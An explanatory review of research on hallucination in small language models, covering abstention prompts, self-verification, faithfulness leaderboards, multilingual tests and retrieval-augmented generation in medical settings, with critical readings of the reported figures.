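The prompt removed nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers but less than a third of the right ones. Slightly more than half of the remaining answers were still wrong. When the same number of answers was selected by a cut-off on stated confidence, 57% were wrong.

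The reward for abstaining seems to matter more than the penalty for a wrong answer. With one version of the prompt, about 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers, not counting abstentions, were wrong whether the penalty was 1 point or 100. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 points reduced that share to 28.5%. Zong and colleagues did not report this comparison for a small open model.

Software can also apply the threshold instead of the model. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its earlier answer was true, and rescaled the probability of "True" using questions with known answers. Keeping only answers with a rescaled probability above 50% left 46 answers per 100 questions, of which 71% were correct. But when the rescaling used TriviaQA's common facts, the method did worse on PopQA than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 75%. A hospital would therefore need to set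 up such a filter using questions like those its staff ask.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential attempt to make a model check itself. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. In the paper's example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it correctly answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

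The model should answer the checking questions without seeing the draft, because it tends to repeat false statements already in its context. When Llama 65B checked its lists of people by profession and birthplace this way, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The method reduced falsehoods mainly by shortening the lists, and most of the remaining names were still wrong.

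A small model may gain less from checking its own answers, because it has fewer facts to check them against. If it has stored the wrong birthplace for someone, the draft and the check will contain the same error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for specialised fields such as engineering, where a model without outside information may confirm its own mistakes.

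Later research has disputed how well models can correct themselves. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), repeated self-feedback improves results on some tasks, but models generally fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and may make it worse. Some apparent successes rely on such feedback. In *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (2025), for example, the checking prompt included the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model can correct itself alone.

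Training may work better than prompting. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that small models, including Gemma 2 2B, hallucinated less after training on examples of verification and still gave about as many answers. Changing only the context or the draft in the prompt made models give fewer correct responses.

### Self-critique with a patient's record

Self-checking is more likely to work when the prompt contains a text to check against. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested it on EHRNoteQA, a set of 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. To collect mistakes, the researchers first had BioMistral 7B answer every question in its own words. GPT-4o compared the answers with clinician-verified ones and marked 348 as wrong. Three medical students reviewed a sample of 100, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict on 94%.

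The self-critique method then has five steps:

1. The model answers the question from the discharge summary.
2. The same model looks for the most serious error in its answer. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. Software retrieves an example from the collection with a similar discharge summary.
4. The model answers again. The new prompt begins "A previous answer had this error", describes the error, and asks for a correction "based strictly on the discharge summary".
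5. The model checks the new answer and keeps the old one if the revision seems worse.

The table gives the share of answers marked correct before and after self-critique. The adjusted figures allow for GPT-4o's marking errors.

| Model | Adjusted | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 48.1% → 50.4% | 53.8% → 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 76.9% → 85.9% | 76.9% → 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% → 94.1% | 89.1% → 90.1% |
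| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% → 92.8% | 88.7% → 92.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.3% → 98.0% | 92.4% → 93.4% |

Liao and colleagues found statistically significant improvements for three of the five models: DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5. But the two sets of results don't match. The adjustment is

adjusted accuracy = (measured accuracy − 0.154) / 0.80

which can enlarge a gain but can't turn a loss into one, as happens for BioMistral. The adjusted results are described as the best that the method achieved, so they may come from different runs or settings and overstate the benefit. DeepSeek's gain is the most convincing because it is large in both columns.

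BioMistral could not do the task properly. Long discharge summaries nearly filled its limit of about 4,000 tokens, and it often produced unrelated biomedical facts instead of criticising its answers. With checking, the other models took roughly two to four times as long per question.

These results measure accuracy, not how often answers contained false statements. An answer could count as wrong because it left out a drug or called a potassium level "low" without giving the recorded value. Self-critique may also have reduced invented details, but the scores don't separate those from omissions.

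Liao and colleagues also tried showing the model a corrected example without asking it to criticise its answer. The prompt gave a wrong answer about another patient, introduced as "a common mistake to avoid", followed by its correction. Unadjusted accuracy fell for all five models, from 0.1 points for Llama to 4.1 for BioMistral. When the prompt also included an example of a good answer, Qwen3 scored 0.6 points higher than with the plain question, but the other four scored lower. The critique therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement from the first method.

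### Fixed formats for the answer

A structured template specifies the parts of an answer and sometimes their length. A template for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) might read: "Explain your reasoning in two to three sentences. Then give an urgency level from A to D and your confidence from 0 to 100."

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) is a paper for a workshop at the VLDB database conference. The researchers tested the effect of limiting explanations to two to three sentences, where their original prompt had allowed up to 150 words. They used 39 cases, each with and without examination findings and test results, for a total of 78 vignettes.

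With the shorter format, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.4% (12 more vignettes correct), and DeepSeek-R1 7B's fell from 50.0% to 29.5% (16 fewer). The published changes of 15.4% and 20.5% are in percentage points, and the relative changes are a 26% increase and a 41% decrease in correct answers. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B each lost less than four percentage points.

DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length before answering, so the limit may have cut off reasoning it needed. Its new score is very low. The scoring accepted either of two adjacent levels in 34 of the vignettes, so random picks would be right about 36% of the time.

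Accuracy here covers only the urgency level. Marimuthu and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B to check whether explanations contained clinical details missing from the patient's message. Mistral, for example, mentioned an abnormal clotting test that the patient had not reported. Under the shorter format, the share of Gemma's explanations with no added details rose from 43.6% to 74.4%, while its accuracy fell slightly. This suggests that the shorter format reduced unsupported statements, but the check also flagged reasonable inferences, and shorter explanations contain fewer statements to flag.

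### Steady answers that are steadily wrong

Users also reword prompts without meaning to change the question. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, a preprint submitted to *JMIR Medical Informatics*, tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The study took 200 questions from each of three medical datasets and put each question in five styles, for a total of 15,000 model calls. The styles were original, formal, simplified, direct, and role-play, which told the model to answer as a physician.

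The consistency score is the share of the five styles that produced the most common answer. If a model answers A, B, B, B and A, its score is 3/5, or 60%. The table gives results for MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions.

| Model | Average consistency | Most common answer right | Range across styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 89% | 40.0% | 35.0–39.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 45.0% | 34.0–50.5% |
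| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 49.0% | 43.5–47.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 76% | 30.0% | 4.0–30.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 70% | 48.0% | 26.5–48.0% |

Hariprasad concludes that role-play prompts reduced accuracy across all models and datasets. Phi-3 Mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 48.0% with direct prompts to 26.5% with role-play. But the detailed results include exceptions. Llama 3.2 got its highest score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, when prompted to answer as a physician.

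Some of the losses may come from formatting. The software cut off every reply after 10 tokens, so a reply that began with an introduction might end before it gave an answer. Phi-3 Mini gave no valid option in 10.5% of its MedQA replies. If most of these were role-play replies, they could explain the whole drop. Meditron, a medical model not trained to follow instructions, gave no valid answer to 99% of the PubMedQA prompts. The study therefore measures compliance with the format as well as accuracy and consistency. It gave the models no way to answer "I don't know".

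Consistency and accuracy were largely independent. Gemma 2 2B gave the same answer in all five styles to 127 of the 200 MedQA questions, and 50 of those answers (39%) were right, about the same as its 40% accuracy overall. A doctor who reworded a question to check Gemma's answer would often get the same answer again, but on these questions that didn't make the answer more likely to be right.

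## How closely small models keep to a text they are given

A model told to be cautious or to follow a format still has to answer from what it has stored. When the prompt includes a text with the necessary facts, the model can copy or rephrase them instead of recalling them, so its limited storage matters much less. For example, a small model that has never stored the dose of a rare drug can still report it from a patient's chart.

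Giving a model the source text should narrow the gap between small and large models without closing it. The model still has to find the right passage, keep track of which date or patient a sentence refers to, and account for negation. It also needs some background knowledge to paraphrase correctly, for example that a raised creatinine level concerns the kidneys. But its stored facts can override the text, as when a model answers "Paris" although the document puts the Olympics in Cape Town. A large model has more stored facts that could do this, so it has no obvious advantage in this respect.

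### How software scores faithfulness

Suppose a doctor's note reads, "We started her on ramipril 5 mg on Tuesday because her blood pressure was 160/95." A model summarises it as, "She began ramipril 10 mg on Tuesday for high blood pressure and heart failure." The summary makes five claims.

| Claim in the summary | Does it follow from the note? |
|---|---|
| She began ramipril | Yes |
| She began it on Tuesday | Yes |
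| The dose was 10 mg | No, the note gives 5 mg |
| She has high blood pressure | Yes, because 160/95 is high |
| She has heart failure | No, the note does not mention it |

The heart failure claim is unsupported even if the patient does have heart failure. The claim about high blood pressure requires a small inference, and careful readers can disagree about how large an inference to allow.

Large tests usually use a classifier to make these judgements. This is a program that estimates how well the source supports the answer, and developers train it on examples labelled as supported or unsupported. Some classifiers score each claim, some label each token and others give the whole answer one score. The choice changes the reported rate. In the example, 40% of the claims are unsupported, but a test that counts whole answers would report a rate of 100%, because the only answer is counted as hallucinated.

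Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, scores whole summaries with a classifier called HHEM. The classifier gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination.

A hallucination detector that gives a whole summary one score can miss a single false sentence in it. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, tested a version of the detector HHEM small enough for a home computer on labelled texts. On short question-and-answer pairs, it caught 67.2% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13.4% of the faithful answers. On summaries, it caught only 32.2% and wrongly flagged 20.6%. They attribute the weaker result to the single score, which stays high when most of a summary is correct. Checking summaries in segments raised the share of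 hallucinations caught to 54.4%, but also raised the share of faithful summaries wrongly flagged to 31%.

These error rates do not apply directly to Vectara's own results. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, the company's leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, a commercial version that performs better than the free one.

### Vectara's old and new leaderboards

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarising an article. Small open models did very well on its original set of short documents. The rates below are from a copy of the leaderboard from 12 August 2025.

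| Model | Parameters | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 2.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 2.8% |

The gap between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 4B is about three summaries in a set of 1,000 articles, although the larger model has 29 times as many parameters. But the set may have been too easy to reveal differences between the models. Vectara replaced it in November 2025, partly because so many models had scores near the top. At rates this low, many of the hallucinations the classifier counts could also be false alarms.

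| | Original set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Length | Short documents | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Classifier | HHEM-2.1 | Commercial HHEM |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |

The hallucination rate for gpt-oss-120b rose more than fourfold between the two sets, with no change to the model. The new set covers medicine, law and finance, and about half of its articles are complex texts, such as a technical manual for a computer chip. Vectara found that rates were higher for complex articles and generally higher for longer ones. It also changed the prompt, which now forbids inference and outside knowledge and limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. A model that scores 3% on the original set is therefore not necessarily more faithful than one that scores 6% on the new set.

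When the new set launched, Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. The rate for IBM's open-weight Granite 4, whose largest version then had 32 billion parameters, was not much higher. Several much more capable models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. These are reasoning models and may do worse because they add sensible inferences that the prompt forbids, but Vectara did not test this explanation. Newer models have since replaced most of the top models, but the results are good evidence that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how closely it keeps to a text.

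The leaderboard's rate is the share of a model's summaries that contain errors. The prompt gives models a sentence to use when they cannot summarise an article, and Vectara leaves those refusals out of the rate. It separately reports the share of articles each model summarised, and its list of the top 25 models included only those that summarised at least 95%.

### A second judge with human-marked examples

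Vectara also runs a leaderboard called FaithJudge, which replaces the classifier with a large language model. This model judges each response using examples of hallucinations that people marked in other models' responses to the same source. The examples show where the source tends to mislead models, and FaithJudge agrees with human judgments more often than earlier automatic methods do.

The measured rates are much higher than on the original leaderboard, but size again makes little difference. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a hallucination rate of 17.0% for Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, 16.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and 15.9% for GPT-4o. Each model gave 511 responses, of which 87, 84 and 81 were hallucinations, and differences of three could easily be due to chance.

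The kind of task matters far more. Llama 3.3 70B hallucinated in 44% of its summaries of 72 deliberately difficult articles, but in only 4% of its answers to 139 questions about supplied passages. GPT-4o's rates were 40% and 5%. A summary has to select and condense material from the whole text, while an answer may need only one sentence of it. A hospital that plans to summarise records should therefore test the model's summaries, even if it knows the model answers questions about the records well.

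### Where very small models fall behind

The advantage of larger models is clearer below about 3 billion parameters. Zhang, Wang and Meng had ten models summarise texts and scored the summaries against those texts with the classifier HHEM. The table gives the results for the Qwen2.5 family. The hallucination score is 1 minus the average HHEM score, so a higher score means the summaries were rated less consistent with the texts on average. It is not the share of summaries that contain hallucinations.

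| Parameters | Hallucination score | Summaries not above the 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.36 | 45% |
| 1.5B | 0.40 | 46% |
| 3B | 0.30 | 35% |
| 7B | 0.27 | 32% |

Zhang, Wang and Meng suggest that intermediate-sized models are less stable, because the 1.5B model scored worse than the 0.5B one. But their shares of failed summaries differ by only one percentage point, which is weak evidence that the 1.5B model is really worse. The improvement from 1.5B to 3B is much larger.

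Even the 7B model's 32% rate may be mostly false alarms. If HHEM wrongly flagged about a fifth of faithful summaries here, as it did in the detection test, a model that never hallucinated would still have a rate of about 21%. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than their rates. Summary length also complicates the comparison, because the smaller Qwen models kept less reliably to the limit of about 100 words, and a very short summary contains little that could be false.

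Models of similar size again differed. About 25% of Gemma 7B's summaries failed, compared with 28% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35% for DeepSeek's distilled version of the same Llama model. The distilled model learned to reason from a larger model's solutions, and this training may have made its summaries less faithful.

### Reading in less common languages

Most faithfulness tests are in English, which makes up a large share of the text that models train on. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five models in four languages. Its benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, asks questions about Wikipedia articles whose answers appear word for word in the article, so it tests reading. An answer counts as a hallucination if the article does not support it.

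GPT-5-mini produced the classifiers' training data by rewriting correct answers with false facts, dates or numbers and marking the altered words. One classifier per language learned from both versions to label every token as supported or unsupported. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported token. Cogito is a family of models that the company Deep Cogito built on Qwen and Llama.

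| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

In English, the 14B model did as well as the 70B model, and even the 0.6B model was usually faithful to the text. In Icelandic, the 0.6B model's hallucination rate was more than three times the 70B model's, and the 12B and 14B models also did worse than the 70B model. This fits the idea that reading needs less stored knowledge than recall but still needs a good command of the language, and that a small model has less capacity for languages that are rare in its training text.

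The ranking did not follow model size. Qwen3 14B had the lowest rate in German, and Cogito 32B did slightly better than Cogito 70B in Icelandic. The five models come from different developers and trained on different amounts of text in each language, so the table does not isolate the effect of size.

The classifier may also exaggerate the effect of language. It labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in both Danish and German, but Thoresen and Smart give no such figure for Icelandic and warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with less training text. Small error rates per token add up over a whole answer. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of supported tokens, independently of one another, the chance that it flags at least one token in a faithful ten-token answer is

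1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

Models also tend to split words of less common languages into more tokens, which gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. The 60% for Icelandic could therefore be well above the true rate. But the same Icelandic classifier checked all five models, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain why the smallest did so much worse than the others. A clinic that works in Icelandic or Danish should test a small model in that language, whatever its English score.

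### Medical textbook passages

Medical text is difficult even for a large open model. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) gave Llama 70B passages from public-domain medical textbooks and had it write a question and answer from each. Medically trained annotators compared the results with the passages and found hallucinations in 1,090 of 5,543 answers (19.7%).

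The study also reports that 98.8% of the responses received the highest plausibility rating. However, the annotators rated how relevant each question and answer was to general medical practice, on a scale from 1 to 5, so the figure does not measure how believable the false answers looked. Only 67 items received a lower rating, so at least 1,023 of the 1,090 hallucinated answers, about 94%, received the highest one. Low relevance ratings therefore could not have identified most of the errors.

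The 19.7% hallucination rate includes answers that were irrelevant or did not follow the instructions, as well as those that departed from the passage. The annotators' flags, which marked disputed facts and other problems, were concentrated in two question formats. The rates below are recalculated from the published counts and would be slightly too high if some items received two flags.

| Question format | Items | Flags per 100 items |
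|---|---|---|
| List | 855 | 43 |
| Multiple choice | 904 | 32 |
| Short answer | 1,261 | 13 |
| True or false | 897 | 12 |
| Several reasoning steps | 1,626 | 11 |

List and multiple-choice questions make up about a third of the items but account for 60% of the flags. Both are harder to write correctly, because a list has to be complete and a multiple-choice question needs clearly wrong options, which the passage may not supply. Without these two formats, there would be about 12 flags per 100 items. That rate may be closer to what a clinician would see when asking the model a simple question about a supplied page, although the model would then have to write only the answer.

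In a second experiment, Colelough and colleagues tested other models on the verified questions and report that the hallucination rate fell from 27.1% at 1 billion parameters to 9.3% at 70 billion. They do not give a rate for each named model, and the six they name are all much larger than 1 billion parameters: Falcon 3 10B, Phi-4 (14B), Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout (109B) and Mistral Large (123B). They also tested two internal models of unstated size. The figures therefore support a general trend with size but do not help in choosing between these models.

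The study also does not state that the models received the textbook passages in this experiment. If they did not, the fall from 27.1% to 9.3% reflects recall at least as much as reading. The 70-billion-parameter model's rate is also less than half of its 19.7% in the first experiment, where it did have the passages. The most likely reason is that answering a question experts have already checked is easier than writing both the question and the answer.

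Questions that asked for the opposite of the usual fact, such as which drug is *not* safe for a patient with HIV, produced more hallucinations in every model. A test of a small model on clinical documents should include some such questions, along with questions that require a complete list. The annotators spent an average of about two minutes on each judgement, so checking 100 answers would take more than three hours.

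## What retrieval adds and where it fails

A model that follows its source can still give a false answer if it has the wrong source. A nurse can paste one patient's chart into a prompt, but a hospital with thousands of pages of guidelines needs software to find the right page for each question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds this search step. However, the search can return passages that don't contain the answer, and these may lead a model to answer a question it would otherwise have declined.

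### The steps from documents to an answer

Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, describe a typical system, which they built for PARROT AI, a Polish project to develop an assistant for doctors. It works in six steps:

1. Splitting: software cuts 18 medical textbooks into passages of 250 tokens, each sharing 50 tokens with the next.
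2. Indexing: an embedding model turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Searching: the software converts the question in the same way and finds the 15 passages with the most similar numbers.
4. Ranking: another model compares these passages with the question, and the software keeps the best five.
5. Building the prompt: the software combines the five passages, the question and the instructions.
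6. Answering: the language model writes its answer and, if told to, cites the passages it used.

The usual measure of similarity between two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Splitting can separate a dose from the sentence that limits it to adults. The passage containing the dose then looks complete, and a model that follows it faithfully may recommend the adult dose for a child. The 50-token overlap prevents this only when the dose and the limit are close together.

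The index may also lack the right passage because nobody added the document. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, built a collection of 500,000 passages from about 2% of English Wikipedia. No search method found a passage containing the answer to any of 500 questions about little-known subjects, where a small model most needs help.

Search can miss the relevant passage even when it is in the index. Searching by meaning may return a passage about the right drug but the wrong disease, because its topic is so close to that of the relevant one. Keyword search, often with a formula called BM25, favours passages that contain the question's rarer words, so it can miss a passage about "myocardial infarction" when the question uses "heart attack".

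Neither search by meaning nor BM25 is always better. On Pandey's other 1,000 questions, search by meaning returned the answer in its top five results 24.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for BM25. (The published overall figures of 16.3% and 10.5% appear to include the 500 questions for which nothing was found.) *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) reports the opposite order for a collection of up to 511,959 company documents, with BM25 ahead at every compared size above about 10 million tokens.

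Ranking can discard the one useful passage that the search found. Even if that passage reaches the prompt, the model may answer from memory or cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. A citation makes an answer easier to check, but a reader who doesn't open the source may trust a false answer more.

### Where medical systems lose the evidence

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had 18 medical experts check these stages separately. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 200 questions, with and without 16 retrieved passages. Half the questions came from real patients and half followed the style of the US medical licensing exam. The passages came from research abstracts, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one statement that a correct answer had to include.

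| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 22% |
| Essential statements that the passages covered | 33% |
| Relevant passages that Llama used | 28% |
| Passages Llama used that were relevant | 43% |

The search missed most of the necessary evidence, and Llama did not use most of the relevant passages it received. Retrieval slightly lowered the factual accuracy and completeness of both models' answers. The largest drop in factual accuracy was 6%, for GPT-4o. The experts agreed only moderately on which statements were true, so these small drops are less certain than the finding that the search performed poorly.

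Llama's accuracy was more than 8% lower when it cited irrelevant passages than when it cited relevant ones. Some of that gap may arise because questions with poor search results are harder. But removing irrelevant passages, combined with rewriting the question before searching, raised Llama's accuracy by 12% on the medical question set MedMCQA and by 8.2% on a harder set, MedXpertQA.

Larger models have this problem too. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a test of three proprietary models on antibiotics for preventing a heart infection. Retrieval lowered the accuracy of two and left the third's about the same.

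### A small collection written for the task

Retrieval can work much better when the collection is narrow and experts have checked it. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 11B on 100 invented consultations about iodinated contrast media, which make blood vessels and organs easier to see on CT scans. One radiologist, who did not know which model had written each answer, found hallucinations in eight of Llama's answers without retrieval and in none with it.

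A hallucination here meant an error that could change the patient's treatment, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. Without the guideline text, the model suggested a total of 5 to 10 millilitres of contrast for a three-year-old weighing 15 kilograms. With the text, it multiplied the child's weight by 1.5 to 2 millilitres per kilogram and suggested 22.5 to 30 millilitres.

The drop from eight to zero is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.012), but a true rate of about 3% could still produce no hallucinations in 100 answers. Three large language models also scored the answers for qualities such as accuracy and safety, but the hallucination count comes from the single radiologist.

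Retrieval improved Llama's average rank among five sets of answers from 4.80 to 3.54, where 1 is best. With retrieval, Llama did not hallucinate, and neither did the three cloud models, which worked without it. The radiologist still ranked the cloud models' answers higher on average: GPT-4o mini at 3.21, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 2.09 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.36.

The search was also unusually easy. The collection had only 66 short passages, written as questions and answers about contrast media, and the software gave Llama four of them each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the passages and two radiologists revised them. Kim and colleagues searched far broader collections, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

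In their main test, Wada and colleagues ran Llama on a cloud service rather than locally and used an OpenAI embedding model for the search. They also checked the system on a workstation with its own graphics card. A hospital that wants to keep questions about patients on its own server needs to run the embedding model there too.

### Passages that are relevant but do not contain the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient only if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory housed the Room 404 that gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant but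 insufficient. A passage placing the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient, although the story is a popular myth. A model that answers faithfully from sufficient passages can therefore still be wrong.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label passages as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched the human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then gave models questions from FreshQA, HotpotQA and the multi-step MuSiQue.

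Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma 2 27B answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1% wrongly when given passages insufficient to answer them. They do not name the set of questions, but the 66.1% fits only MuSiQue, where it would mean 183 wrong answers to the 277 questions with insufficient passages. The 10.2% would then cover all 500 MuSiQue questions, including those with sufficient passages.

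The two percentages therefore describe different groups of questions. The 277 may be harder than average, but that can't explain the increase. Without passages, Gemma gave 51 wrong answers in total. Even if all 51 were among the 277, its error rate on them would have been 18%. Insufficient passages raised it to 66%, apparently because Gemma stopped declining questions it could not answer.

Retrieval had a different effect on Mistral 7B, which rarely declined to begin with. The table combines questions with sufficient and insufficient passages.

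| Questions and passages | Right | Declined | Wrong | Error share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, none | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% | 91% |
| MuSiQue, retrieved | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 67% |
| HotpotQA, none | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% | 65% |
| HotpotQA, retrieved | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% | 49% |

On both datasets, Mistral gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones with retrieval. But on MuSiQue, retrieval also made it more likely to guess when it didn't know the answer, raising the rate from 68% to 83%. The net effect on false answers depends on how often a model already guesses, because a cautious model has more abstentions that could turn into wrong answers than one that answers almost everything.

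Better search would not remove all these errors. Even with sufficient passages, Gemma answered only 23% of the MuSiQue questions correctly. On HotpotQA, whose questions need fewer steps, it answered 64% correctly.

### Teaching a system to decline when the search fails

Blocking the answer whenever the passages are insufficient would also block correct answers. Gemma answered 38% of the HotpotQA questions correctly even with insufficient passages. Sometimes a model can answer from memory alone, and sometimes a passage supplies one missing fact that the model can combine with others from memory.

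Joren and colleagues instead combined the judgement of whether the context was sufficient with the model's own confidence, and withheld answers with a low combined score. At the strictest settings on HotpotQA, Gemma's remaining answers were more than 10% more accurate than with a cut-off on confidence alone, but there was no difference on MuSiQue. The model that judged sufficiency had 24 billion parameters, so running it alongside a 27-billion-parameter model would almost double the memory needed.

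Training Mistral to decline questions did not work. Joren and colleagues changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of 2,000 examples, all 400 with insufficient passages, and fine-tuned the model on the full set. On MuSiQue, the share of questions it declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples still trained it to answer, including any with insufficient passages.

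In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) also found that the language model often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer when the retrieved information was insufficient. They identify this as a major source of error.

### Small models given noisy passages

Pandey's results look much worse for small models. Pandey sorted the questions by whether each model could answer them without passages. The model then received either ordinary search results, most of which lacked the answer, or a passage chosen because it contained the answer. The table shows the share of questions the Qwen2.5 models answered correctly.

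| Parameters | Could not answer alone: search results | Answer passage | Could answer alone: search results | Answer passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| 3B | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| 7B | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

The 7B model could answer 18.5% of the questions without help. With ordinary search results, it gained 8 points on the remaining 81.5% and lost 51.2 points on the questions it already knew:

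0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 points

When the passage contains the answer, the same calculation gives a gain of about 4 points. Pandey concludes that the main obstacle for small models is using the text rather than finding it.

The scoring makes this conclusion less certain. An answer counted as right only if it matched the expected words exactly, apart from small differences such as capital letters. "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong because the expected answer was "Canberra". If a model gave a one-word answer from memory but a full sentence when it had a passage, this scoring would make it appear to have lost its knowledge.

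On questions the 7B model couldn't answer alone, accepting such answers raises its score from 14.6% to about 21%. Another 24% of its failures when given the answer passage were refusals, which are unhelpful but not false. Software also chose the passages by searching for the answer's words, so some may have mentioned the answer without answering the question.

Other failures were real errors. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model described the peninsula as "a large body of water". When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, it named Liam Neeson, one of the film's actors, instead of Steven Spielberg.

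Small models appear to read better on more lenient tests. Mistral 7B's accuracy on MuSiQue more than quadrupled with retrieval when a language model graded the answers, and even a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model was usually faithful to English Wikipedia articles. Pandey's results are stronger evidence that irrelevant passages distract small models than that they can't use passages at all. Telling the 3B model to use the passages only if they helped hardly reduced the distraction. It scored 19.5% with no passages, 12.0% when told to answer from the passages and 12.5% with the new instruction.

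### Strict citations and step-by-step instructions

Pawlik and Deniziak tested whether a different prompt could help models use the passages better. They gave 500 MedQA licensing questions to six open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters and compared four prompts: the question without passages, a plain instruction to use the passages, a requirement to cite a source for every claim, and a step-by-step clinical reasoning procedure.

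The plain and citation prompts generally gave higher accuracy than prompting without passages. Gemma 2 27B gained the most, at 41.2 points. Part of this large gain may come from formatting, because the software looked for the word "Answer" followed by a letter and could miss a right answer written differently. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the citation prompt and no passages was small enough to be chance.

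The step-by-step prompt substantially lowered accuracy in all six models. Its steps were to gather evidence, explain the disease, rule out the other options and check the result. Chain-of-thought prompting without retrieval often helps with exam questions, so the drop in accuracy may come from this long procedure or from combining it with five textbook passages.

The prompts also changed how much of each answer resembled the source. Software flagged a sentence as unsupported if its similarity to the retrieved text was below 0.22. It flagged about 95% to 98% of sentences under the step-by-step prompt. Under the strict-citation prompt, it still flagged 87% to 88% for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

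The software compared short sequences of letters, so it could flag a correct paraphrase and pass a copied sentence with the wrong dose. These percentages are therefore not hallucination rates, but they do suggest that step-by-step answers contain more material from the model's memory. Pawlik and Deniziak propose warning doctors about unusually long answers because answer length correlated strongly with unsupported sentences (0.81). However, they calculated this correlation from averages for each model and prompt, so it doesn't establish that a long answer to a particular question is less reliable than a short one.

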